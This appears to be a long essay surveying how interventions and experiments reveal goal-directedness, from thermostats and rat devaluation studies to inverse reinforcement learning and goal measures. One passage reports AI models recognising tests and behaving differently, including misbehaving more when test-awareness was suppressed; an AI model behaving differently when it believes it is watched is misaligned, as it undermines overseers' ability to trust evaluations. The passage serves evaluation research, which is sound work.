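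If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is only 0.3, so a mouse that is after cheese should try to go right. If we change q to 0.1, the cheese is usually on the left, the two probabilities swap, and the mouse should try to go left. If we instead keep q at 0.9 and change p to 0.25, the mouse usually slips in the wrong direction. It should again try to go left, because it will probably slip to the right, where the cheese usually is. In general, trying to go right gives a higher chance of cheese than trying to go left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice flips whenever p or q crosses one half. A mouse that turns right only out of habit wouldn't respond to either change.

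The mouse can only adapt to a change that it knows about. One way to ensure this is to keep each change in place over many trials, until the mouse has learned about it and its behaviour has settled down. With that in place, an investigator can follow a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. Pick two variables, W and V, from the full set of ordinary and mechanism variables. Hold all the others fixed, and change W. If V's probabilities change under any setting of the others, draw an arrow from W to V. Repeat this for every pair. For the mouse, there will be arrows from p and from q to its decision rule.
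2. Find out whether the mouse cares about something for its own sake or only as a means. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, so position was only a means. Nothing comes after getting the cheese in this model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse's response to q stays.
3. Check that the mouse responds because of what its choice can achieve. Cut the link between its choice and its position, so that it lands on a random square whatever it does. If it stops responding to q, mark the arrow from q to the decision rule as "terminal".
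4. Read off the result. The variable whose mechanism has a terminal arrow going into it is a decision. The variable whose mechanism has a terminal arrow coming out of it is a utility, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake.

The interventions identify the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its utility. This result is expected, but the investigator didn't have to assume in advance that there was an agent or what it wanted.

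The procedure can also expose mistakes. Other researchers had proposed a recommender system that would gain nothing from changing its users' opinions, because its score was the number of clicks predicted from a model of each user's *initial* opinions. A causal diagram seemed to confirm that this was safe. Kenton and colleagues point out that such user models often come from past click data. If recommendations affected people's opinions differently, the data would change, and so would the user model and the system's policy. On that reading, the system does adapt to how it influences people.

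Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure always gives the right answer under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every intervention, which no real mouse does. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label other things as decisions. It also wrongly identifies two agents with the same goal, such as a person and a robot assistant, as a single agent. The answer also depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the investigator leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the utility, and the mouse seems to want the right-hand square for its own sake.

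A thermostat fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on at 18 degrees and leave it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewired heater, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count as an agent. They take the same view of most AI systems trained by trial and error with rewards. The training process adapts to its environment, but the finished policy no longer changes, so in general it isn't an agent by itself.

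This is consistent with a thermostat's behaviour being goal-directed, because being an agent in this sense requires more than persistence. Opening a window changes the circumstances in which the thermostat acts, which it can compensate for. Rewiring the heater changes what the thermostat's action does, which is a harder test. People usually adapt to this kind of change. For example, someone steering a boat with a tiller for the first time soon learns to push it left to turn right.

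Including the creation process seems less satisfactory, because the timer's designers would also have built something else if heaters cooled rooms. The timer together with its designers is therefore an agent too, and the test no longer distinguishes it from the thermostat. Finding out which device is regulating the temperature requires testing both without their designers.

### Working back from an action to its purpose

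Sometimes investigators have only the data left by an action that has already taken place. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, ask how you could tell from such data whether somebody had been operating a heater. In their example, the room is always warm, and the heater is on exactly when the weather is bad. In their causal model, the weather and the heater both affect the temperature but not each other, so they should vary independently. Since they don't, either the model is missing a connection or an agent has been adjusting the heater.

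Compagno and Zennaro represent the agent with two copies of the model that share the same background conditions. One copy describes what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. The other describes what actually happened, and there the agent sets the heater according to the temperature in the first copy. The heater is on because the room would otherwise have been cold. This avoids the backwards causation that made teleology disreputable, but it requires the agent to work out what would happen if it did not intervene. They assume that the agent knows the causal structure of the house and that the weather doesn't change noticeably before the agent acts.

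In 10,000 simulated cases without an agent, a statistical test found no relation between the weather and the heater. With an agent that turned the heater on if the temperature would otherwise have been low, the test found one. The agent's rule is a bit odd, though, because it turns the heater off whenever the room would have been warm, even if only because the heater was on. Taken literally, the rule leaves the room cold in about a quarter of cases, so the agent leaves a detectable pattern but doesn't heat the house very well.

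An ordinary thermostat left out of the model would produce the same kind of pattern. So if the rest of the model is right, the method can detect that something is controlling the heater, but it can't distinguish a person from a thermostat.

Compagno and Zennaro's other example concerns what an agent is aiming at. Smoking causes pleasure and deposits tar in the lungs. Because both effects follow from the same action, watching a smoker doesn't settle which effect the smoking is for. They propose changing the effects one at a time. In their simulation, the amount of smoking changed when they removed the pleasure but not when they removed the lung damage. This is a sensible way to test a simple case, although they note that trying every combination of effects soon becomes impractical when an action has many.

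Some interventions leave no trace in the data, such as when an agent sets the heater exactly as the house would have set it anyway. Compagno and Zennaro compare this to an old philosophical puzzle about a person who lowers an arm at exactly the speed an anaesthetised arm would fall. But a further intervention might reveal the difference, because the person would presumably stop if you put a hot cup of tea under the arm.

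### Why an experiment is not a counterfactual

All of these tests compare what a system does under different conditions. The following example shows why you could not learn every counterfactual about the system from them, no matter how many you ran.

Suppose a hidden fair coin sets u to 0 or 1, and an experimenter can set a cue x to 0 or 1. System A acts when u = 1, and System B acts when u = x.

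| Cue x | Coin u | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | does nothing | acts |
| 0 | 1 | acts | does nothing |
| 1 | 0 | does nothing | does nothing |
| 1 | 1 | acts | acts |

Both systems act half the time whether the experimenter sets x to 0 or 1, so even a million trials would show no effect of the cue on either system.

If the cue x was 1 in a trial and the system acted, the coin must have come up 1. If x had been 0 and the coin had landed the same way, A would still have acted, but B would not. In every other trial too, changing x would change whether B acts but not whether A does.

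A difference like this could matter for goals. Suppose an experimenter offers two animals one lid per trial, either red or blue, with a different food under each colour. The first animal is hungry half the time, and opens whatever lid it gets, but only when it is hungry. The second is always hungry, but its craving switches at random between the two foods, and it opens the lid only if the colour matches. Both animals open half of the red lids and half of the blue lids they are offered. The experimenter might well report that neither animal cares about colour, although the second is after a particular food on every trial.

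Bareinboim and colleagues adapt a medical version of the example from Pearl. A randomised trial finds that a treatment has no effect on the survival rate. The treatment might do nothing to anybody, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. The trial would give the same result either way, so if a patient took the treatment and died, you can't tell from the trial whether the treatment caused the death.

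To separate A from B, you need to change x while keeping the coin fixed. This is often easy with software, where the coin is a random number generator. Two runs of the program from the same starting point, one with each cue, are enough. But nobody can return an animal to exactly the state it was in before a trial, just as Pearl notes that nobody can rerun a drug experiment on people who have already taken the drug.

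An experimenter has some ways round this. Testing the same animal twice works if the hidden factor lasts, as a settled taste for one food would, but not if it is a passing craving. The experimenter could put both lids out at once, so that the craving is the same for both colours, although the second lid might change how the animal reacts to the first. Or a neuroscientist might find the craving in the animal's brain and measure it, and then u would no longer be hidden. Bareinboim and colleagues similarly point out that if you know a system's mechanisms, meaning the equations that govern it, you can work out any counterfactual by simulating them.

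They also show that the hidden coin is a typical case. According to their *causal hierarchy theorem*, information from one level almost always leaves some questions at the higher levels open. "Almost always" here means that if you drew a causal model at random, the chance of getting one in which experiments settle every counterfactual would be zero. To prove this, they take a typical model and change how a small fraction of cases respond, so that some counterfactuals change but the result of every possible experiment stays the same.

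*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* mentions an important exception. Experiments do settle the counterfactuals when a system is fully deterministic, with no hidden randomness. A working thermostat is close to this, which is why a single open window was so informative. A program with its random numbers fixed is another example.

The theorem leaves only some counterfactual questions open. Suppose a system acts on 90 per cent of trials when x is 1 and on 10 per cent when x is 0. Then on at least 80 per cent of trials it would act if x were 1 but not if x were 0, however the hidden factors work. Strong effects like this put tight limits on the counterfactuals, and they are common where people suspect a goal, because people usually suspect one when a system adjusts reliably. The gap between intervention and counterfactual matters most when behaviour is noisy or when an experiment finds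 no effect.

### Running out of tests, and tests that interfere

Even a deterministic system has more counterfactuals than anyone can test. You can open the window by any amount, at any hour and in any weather. Kenton and colleagues say in a footnote that measuring a decision rule with complete precision would take an infinite number of games. They also check every pair of variables, and the number of comparisons this takes grows very quickly. With 20 yes-or-no variables, it could be almost 100 million. They mention faster procedures, but these usually require more assumptions.

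In practice, investigators assume that similar conditions give similar results. If a thermostat responds correctly at 5 degrees and at 15, it will probably do so at 10. This assumption is reasonable for a thermostat that uses a metal strip, because we know how metal expands, but riskier for one controlled by a computer program, which might contain a special instruction for one day of the year.

It also helps to choose tests that rule out particular alternatives. In *Introducing Project Telos*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues plan to do this with language models that navigate a grid. They want to add walls, move the target, or shift the model to another square halfway through, and later to give it conflicting goals. If the model keeps heading for the target, explanations such as memorised routes become less likely. In early trials, they asked the model for its move at each square separately instead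 of following it along one route. On one grid, its moves at two neighbouring squares pointed towards each other, so it would have gone back and forth forever once it reached either one. A test run that missed those two squares would not have revealed the problem. Arghal and colleagues leave open how many errors of this kind a system can make and still count as goal-directed.

A test can also change the behaviour it measures. The finks in the previous section were far-fetched ways to do this, but ordinary tests do it too. The mouse on the ice has to learn about every change the investigator makes, so by the end of the experiment it may have habits that it didn't have at the start. AI systems may behave differently if they recognise a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card (the safety document published with the model), in which OpenAI reports more signs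 of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so we also need to intervene to find out whether recognition affects its behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content, as Transformer reported in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The model then remarked less often that it was in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement over them.

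## How do experiments show that an animal acts for a goal?

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it in order to get the food, or out of what psychologists call *habit*. Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, defines habitual processes using Edward Thorndike's law of effect. According to this law, a reward strengthens the connection between what the animal perceives and what it does. After enough rewards, the sight of the lever triggers a press. The rat doesn't need to know that pressing brings food, or to want food at the time.

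A rat may press a lever to get food or out of habit, and counting its presses on an ordinary day can't show which. Experimenters therefore give the rat a reason to stop wanting the food. A rat that was pressing for the food will press less straight away, while one with a habit will carry on. This method, *outcome devaluation*, is the best-established experimental test of a counterfactual about an animal's goals.

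### A belief and a desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action by its goal. The action must depend on a belief that it brings about some outcome, and on a desire for that outcome. They defended the proposal in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), where they wrote that the belief and the desire must also interact rationally. A rat that wants food and believes that pressing brings food should press. If it loses either the desire or the belief, it should stop.

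These criteria are stricter than plasticity and persistence. A rat that presses a lever out of habit can still reach it from any corner of the cage and climb over a block of wood in its way. Psychologists wouldn't call its pressing goal-directed unless it also depended on what the rat currently wants and on what pressing currently does. A thermostat meets only the first of these criteria. Turning its dial down from 20 degrees to 15 stops the heating at once, much as a rat stops working for food it no longer wants. But nothing in the thermostat corresponds to a belief about what the heater does, which is why it failed the test with the rewired heater.

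### Changing what the animal wants

Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the first devaluation experiment of this type in 1981. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how it worked:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the lever, one group ate the pellets and then became ill from an injection of lithium chloride. After several rounds of this, they ate fewer pellets. A comparison group also became ill, but not after eating the pellets they had worked for.
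3. Both groups went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

Experimenters use a comparison group because illness might make any rat sluggish. The lever delivers no pellets during the test because a rat pressing out of habit might otherwise get a pellet it now finds disgusting and learn to press less. Without pellets, the rat can draw only on its existing knowledge that pressing used to produce pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. Both groups gradually stop pressing when no food comes, so experimenters look at the difference between them.

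Balleine and colleagues' experiment shows how much this precaution matters. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse. The actions earned a sugar solution in a single session. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, which earlier experiments had found was too late to put rats off the sugar. During the session, the two groups acted at almost the same rates. The first group performed 5.8 first actions and 6.9 second actions a minute, and the other group performed 5.5 and 6.5.

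The next day, without sugar, the rats that had been ill straight away performed fewer second actions than the others, but about as many first actions. When the experimenters later brought the sugar back, these rats soon cut down on both. If the sugar had been there in the first test, both actions would have seemed to depend on the rats' existing knowledge.

Balleine and colleagues suspected that the rats hadn't yet discovered that they disliked the sugar, because they hadn't tasted it since falling ill. If so, the first action needn't have been a habit. In a second experiment they made every rat ill immediately, then let half of them taste the sugar again and gave the rest water. The rats that tasted the sugar again performed the first action less often in the test, but tasting it made no difference to the second action. The researchers propose that the action closest to the reward responds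 more automatically to anything associated with the reward, while earlier actions depend on the value that the animal has learned from experience. That would make a fall in the second action alone weaker evidence of a belief and a desire than it seems.

Heyes and Dickinson give a similar warning. Rats adjust their behaviour when they are made thirsty instead of hungry, but only if they have previously had a sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who expected the switch alone to change how much rats want the sugar solution might see no change in behaviour and decide that it was not goal-directed. So when an animal fails the test, either it isn't acting for the outcome or the experimenter hasn't changed its desire for that outcome.

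### Changing what the action does

The matching test of the belief, *contingency degradation*, makes the action pointless but leaves the food as attractive as ever. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical experiment, in which an animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then starts delivering the food whether or not the animal presses, and the animal presses less.

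Suppose the rat has a 5 per cent chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses, and no chance otherwise. Pressing raises the probability of a pellet by 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that the rat also has a 5 per cent chance in any second when it doesn't press. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, but pressing now raises the probability by 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. A rat that tracks the effect of its presses should notice that it can stop pressing.

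A rat given free pellets might also stop pressing the lever because it is full or busy eating. One way to check is to train the rat to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar, then give it free pellets only. A full rat would press both levers less, whereas a rat that knows which lever produces which food should mainly neglect the pellet lever. Using two levers also improves the devaluation test, because the rat can eat its fill of one food and then choose between the levers, with its overall hunger the same for both choices.

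A harsher version of the test makes the action prevent the reward. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because it had learned that the signal meant food was coming. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died away because food no longer followed the signal. Once the pigeon had stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pecking resumed. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials.

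The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that animals in such experiments may still get food fairly often, perhaps often enough to reasonably keep believing that approaching it works. But the pigeon started pecking again after trials in which it had got food by *not* pecking, which is hard to explain if it was acting on a belief about what pecking achieves. In the wild, approaching a sign of food usually leads to food, so this pigeon would look as purposeful as any other bird. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that you have to put animals in situations where the usual connections don't hold to tell whether they act for a goal. This seems right, and it is also the reason for opening a window to test the thermostat and the timer.

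### When an action becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams reported that devaluation stopped affecting how rats behaved once they had enough practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once they disliked the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The usual explanation is that animals have a goal-directed process and a habitual one, and that practice shifts control from the first to the second. Rats also form habits readily when trained on an *interval schedule*, in which food becomes available only after some time has passed and the next press collects it. Pressing faster on this schedule brings hardly any more food.

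An action is rarely controlled entirely by a goal-directed process or entirely by a habitual one. Butterfill points out that in Dickinson's experiments, rats pressed less for devalued food but didn't stop. The drop is puzzling if the pressing was a habit, and the remaining presses are puzzling if it was goal-directed. Butterfill's answer is that both processes influenced the pressing at the same time. On this view, the distinction between goal-directed and habitual applies to the processes behind actions, not to the actions themselves.

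A less interesting possibility is that the rats still liked the pellets a bit. The method is weak here because experimenters infer a habit from the absence of an effect. For example, *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* (September 2026) reports that 20 ordinary mice, after long training on an interval schedule, showed no significant drop in pressing after devaluation (p = 0.17), and it classes their behaviour as habitual. But a p-value of 0.17 only means that chance could fairly easily have produced a drop as large as the one observed, not that the mice ignored the change.

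Turner and Balleine (2023, *Stimulus control of habits*) agree that no established test gives positive evidence of a habit. They trained rats with two signals, each indicating which of two responses would earn food. Both responses earned the same food. If each signal triggers its own response directly, the rats should still make the right response to each signal after the food has lost its value, and they did. Sluggishness, or confusion about the devaluation, would not explain why they matched responses to signals.

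### People are harder to train into habits

In one experiment, 31 volunteers pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one day. No other experiment had found this effect of practice in people when de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, published five failed attempts to produce it.

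In de Wit and colleagues' first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant electric shocks. A white square on the left of the screen meant that a shock to the left wrist was coming unless they pressed the left pedal, and likewise on the right. One group practised twice with each square and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist, told the students so, and showed them the squares again. Correct presses fell by 74 percentage points on the disconnected side and by 2 points on the other. The extra practice did not make the students significantly less sensitive to the change.

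The next experiment replaced the shocks with loud noises, and the squares with patterns in the middle of the screen so that nobody could ignore one side. Three groups of 24 people practised with each pattern 4, 48 or 96 times. When a noise no longer came, presses to avoid it fell by 79 points on average, and the group with the most practice was no less flexible than the group with the least.

A third experiment put people under time pressure. Forty-three volunteers learned which key to press for each of four abstract logos to win coins. They practised with two of the logos 160 times and with the other two 32 times. Then the experimenters announced a "stock market crash" that made some coins worth less than nothing, and showed the logos in rapid succession. People made mistaken presses no more often for the logos they had practised more than for the other two. The last two experiments repeated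 the original snack study and didn't reproduce its result.

These failures don't prove that practice has no effect. In the shock experiment, the statistical evidence favoured no effect over some effect by less than two to one. But the experiments were large enough that they should usually have detected an effect half the size of the original. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* still describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans, which seems overstated for humans.

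One reason for the difference may be how clearly people understand the devaluation. Someone who has just watched an experimenter unplug the electrode knows that the shock won't come. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that when devaluation is weak, researchers mistake goal-directed actions for habits. This problem would affect the animal experiments too, so many of them check separately that the animals now eat less of the food. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a study from February 2026, also controlled for how full the mice were. On one test day, each mouse filled up on the flavour it had worked for, and on the other it filled up on a different flavour, so it was similarly full both times. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

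The human results also matter for psychiatry. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder are more likely than others to keep pressing the pedal after the shock is gone, and some researchers attribute this to unusually strong habits. But the test measures only the balance between habits and goals, so a person might also fail it because their goal-directed control is weak. De Wit and colleagues think their results favour this second explanation, since even a lot of practice did not make healthy people fail.

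### From the test to the brain

The devaluation test let neuroscientists ask which parts of the brain make lever pressing depend on the value of the food, rather than which parts make a rat press at all. Much of this work concerns the *striatum*, a structure deep in the brain, especially its outer upper part (dorsolateral) and inner upper part (dorsomedial).

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, damaged the dorsolateral striatum in some rats and performed sham surgery on others. Both groups then learned to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, which normally produce habits. Afterwards, the experimenters made some rats in each group ill with lithium chloride and gave the others harmless salt water. The lithium reduced how much sucrose the rats ate by a similar amount in both groups, so the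 brain damage had not changed how well the devaluation worked. Among the rats made ill, only those with brain damage pressed the lever less. Those with sham surgery had formed a habit and kept pressing.

Damage to the dorsomedial striatum has the opposite effect. In *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning* (2005), rats learned to press two levers for two different outcomes. Damage to the rear part of this region before training made them insensitive to devaluation and contingency degradation. They still pressed the levers, but their choice of lever did not depend on which outcome they wanted or on what pressing achieved. They therefore failed both tests that correspond to Heyes and Dickinson's criteria.

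One lesion made rats act more for the outcome, and the other made them act less for it. If damage to the striatum merely made rats clumsy or forgetful, you would expect both lesions to change their behaviour in the same direction. Taken together, the two results are therefore much better evidence than either would be alone that the two processes rely on at least partly different machinery.

It is less clear what each region does. A rat with a lesion from before training might be unable to learn what a lever produces, or it might learn this but be unable to use it. *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007) reports that the lower (ventral) striatum is critical for learning, while the dorsal striatum matters for performance but not for learning. Researchers can separate learning from performance by silencing a region during the test but not during training. The 2005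 study did this, in addition to using lesions, by injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily quietens neurons.

Both regions work with other parts of the brain. In *Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation*, Faure, Haberland and colleagues (2005) found that rats also fail to form normal habits after damage to the pathway that supplies the dorsal striatum with dopamine. Brain scans suggest a similar division in people, though the evidence is only correlational. According to de Wit and colleagues, people with stronger connections between the caudate and part of the prefrontal cortex did better in the coin task, while those with stronger connections between the rear putamen and the premotor cortex did worse. The caudate and putamen roughly correspond to the dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum in rats.

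### Does finding the part explain the behaviour?

Neuroscientists often call a circuit *necessary* for a behaviour if silencing it stops the behaviour, and *sufficient* if activating it starts the behaviour. In *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior*, Gomez-Marin (2017) accepts that such experiments are legitimate in principle but denies that they explain behaviour.

He objects to the word "sufficient" because it leaves out the other conditions that have to hold. He quotes Ernest Nagel's observation that turning a switch isn't really enough to light a room. Similarly, if activating a circuit makes a cat chase a mouse, that was all the experimenter had to do with that cat in that laboratory, but the chase also depended on other conditions.

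Claims that a circuit is necessary have the same problem. Silencing a circuit can have side effects elsewhere, and other circuits may do the same job, so a lesion can fail to reveal a part that normally matters. Animals also compensate for disturbances, and the more persistent an animal is, the more likely it is to reach the food another way after an experimenter removes the part it usually relies on.

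Gomez-Marin also complains that researchers count anything they can measure as a behaviour and then look for its circuit. This is a fair criticism of some work, but it doesn't apply well to the striatum experiments. Adams and Dickinson had developed the devaluation test more than 20 years earlier to answer a question about what rats know and want. So when Yin and colleagues used it, they already had a reason to distinguish pressing that depends on the food's value from pressing that doesn't. The effects of the lesions were also evidence against the idea that a single process controls all lever pressing.

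Still, Gomez-Marin is right on the main point that a lesion mostly helps to identify a mechanism's parts, not how they work together. Knowing that a rat needs its dorsomedial striatum to adjust to devaluation doesn't tell us how it combines its knowledge that pressing the lever brings pellets with its disgust at the pellets to stop pressing. Gomez-Marin would prefer models that generate the behaviour themselves. But lesion results would help in building such a model, since one lesion removes the sensitivity to value and another preserves it, and a good model should do the same when damaged in the corresponding ways.

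Recordings from individual neurons can provide some of the information that lesions don't. In 2024 Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues reported on mice that had to visit four places in a maze repeatedly, in a fixed order, to get a reward at each. The experimenters kept changing the places, but the four always formed a loop. Experienced mice learned this, and on their first trial with a new set of places they could already head back from the fourth place to the first.

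Most of the neurons the team recorded in the medial frontal cortex tracked how far the mouse had progressed towards its next goal. One cell might fire when the mouse was halfway there, however long the route was and wherever the goal was. The team called these *goal-progress cells*. Some also fired at a fixed point in the sequence after a particular step, such as two goals after the mouse visited a certain place. El-Gaby and colleagues proposed that these cells together store the whole sequence of upcoming steps and help select the next one.

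This is closer to an explanation than a lesion result is, because it describes what the cells do and how their activity could lead to an action. But a cell can track progress towards a goal without helping the mouse to get there, just as a car's mileage counter records distance without moving the car. To find out whether the mouse uses these cells, someone would have to change their activity halfway along a route and see whether the mouse then went to the wrong place.

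## Can interventions single out one goal?

To use the devaluation test, an experimenter must first guess what the rat is pressing for. Without a good guess, the experimenter has to choose among all the goals the rat could have, some of which fit any behaviour.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, explains how to construct one. It takes the form of a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Take any system, and suppose you know what it would do after every possible history h. Then define:

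U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The system collects 1 at every step and would have collected less by doing anything else, so it maximises U perfectly. The timer on the second heater maximises a function like this, and so does the constantly twitching robot in Shah's example. Shah concludes that you can't infer that a system has a goal from the fact that its behaviour maximises some utility function.

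Intervening doesn't help, because U already covers every history, including those in which someone opens a window. If you open the window at noon and the timer does nothing, then doing nothing was worth 1 under U. If the heater had come on, that would have been worth 1. Because U fits whatever happens, it can't be used to predict the result. Opening a window could, however, have refuted the hypothesis that the thermostat is keeping the room at about 20 degrees.

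One reply is to restrict what the utility can depend on. According to *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, the interesting question is whether a system maximises utility over something specific, such as the final state of the world. Suppose the utility can depend only on the temperature of the room. The timer heats an 18-degree room at six in the morning but not at noon, so no preference about temperature explains this. The timer could be indifferent to temperature, but then temperature isn't its goal. Shah also expects that a system that explicitly represents the function it maximises will usually be goal-directed, since such a function has to be fairly simple.

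### Finding a reward by experiment

Many candidate utility functions remain after we rule out those that reward whatever the system does. Computer scientists call the task of choosing among them *inverse reinforcement learning*. In the usual version, they assume that an agent acts optimally for some reward function, which gives each state of its environment a number, and try to work out the numbers from what the agent does.

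Watching an agent in one environment generally isn't enough to identify its goal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, as long as it values y less than x and passes through y only when it lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that it values y and roughly how the two rewards compare.

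Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design any environment can find all the rewards this way. The method has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. In each state, the agent can either stay there or switch to a partner state, and it will choose the better of the two. The experimenter keeps the winners, pairs them up again, and continues until one is left. The same procedure with the losers finds the worst state.
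2. Find the value of every other state. The agent can stay where it is, or take a gamble that puts it in the worst state with probability α and in the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1.

Each experiment tests all the states at once and roughly halves the remaining possibilities. With 100 states, about 20 experiments would determine every value to within 0.01.

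The scale of the rewards is arbitrary. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so they can't be told apart by experiment. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in dollars or cents, and they don't regard the two as different rewards. That seems right, so some underdetermination is harmless.

The proof needs several assumptions:

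- The agent always acts optimally, so it must also know how each new environment works.
- Its reward depends only on the state it is in, and is the same function in every environment.
- There is a finite list of states, and the experimenter knows what they are.
- The experimenter can make any action lead from any state to any other, with any probability.
- The experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state, not just in the ones it happens to visit.
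- The agent isn't indifferent between all the states. An indifferent agent could do anything, including exactly what an agent with a goal would do.

Animals violate most of these assumptions. A rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit would appear to find pressing rewarding, and a rat's rewards change if it gets full during the experiment. Amin and Singh call such complete control of an environment unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. Using a series of mazes was effective when they chose each one to rule out as many reward functions as possible.

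### When nobody knows what the system believes

What an agent does depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. A mouse that turns left when the cheese is on the right may dislike cheese, or it may think the cheese is on the left. Amin and Singh avoid this problem by assuming that the agent knows how its environment works. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that knows its training environment but whose beliefs about other environments are unknown.

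Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It wants as many patients as possible to recover, and it has correctly learned how often patients recover on each treatment and how this goes together with their blood pressure. Then a hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models that agree about everything the AI saw in training but disagree about these new patients. Their equations give the following recovery rates:

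| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, according to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, according to the second model | 80% | 40% |

The models can disagree because unmeasured factors affect both blood pressure and recovery. Patients who naturally have a certain blood pressure may differ in other ways from patients who have it because of a drug.

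An AI that had learned the first model would give the new patients B, and one that had learned the second would give them A. Both AIs have the same goal, and they behaved identically in training. Suppose the first model is true but the AI has learned the second. It prescribes A, and 80 per cent of the new patients fail to recover. Someone watching might well mistake its false belief for a different goal.

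In this example, the AI's behaviour in training shows that its estimate of how much better B is than A for the new patients must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, out of a possible range from −1 to 1. Knowing how the AI behaves in several environments generally narrows the range, but the range widens if the AI may have a goal of its own that only resembles recovery. If that goal is met in at least 90 per cent of the cases where a patient recovers, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If nobody knows how the goal is related to recovery, the range is −1 to 1, so the training data give no information about what the AI would choose.

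Some goals are about counterfactuals, and these are even harder to detect. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that intends to be fair, in the sense that it expects each person to do as well as they would have done if they had belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with this intention, so behaviour alone can never show that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it comes close to being fair.

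These results are compatible with Amin and Singh's because the two papers study different situations. Amin and Singh's experimenter watches the agent in each new environment after it has learned how that environment works, while Bellot and colleagues ask what you can predict about an environment where you haven't watched the agent. If the hospital could safely let the AI treat some of the new patients and learn from the results, it would soon find out which treatment the AI preferred. The limits matter most where nobody can run that trial, for instance when a wrong choice would kill people.

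### Measuring goal-directedness in bits

So far we have assumed that the agent has a goal and pursues it as well as its beliefs allow. Real mice make mistakes, so we might also ask how strongly their behaviour points to a given goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, which measures how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing the goal than by guessing at random.

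The prediction has to allow for imperfect agents. For each level of success at the goal, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so as to assume nothing else about the agent. For a single decision, this gives the choice d in situation s the probability

p(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the utility you'd expect from that choice and the sum covers all the options d′. The number β describes how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more often. With n options, the measure is then

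MEG = max over β of the average of [log p(d | s) − log(1/n)],

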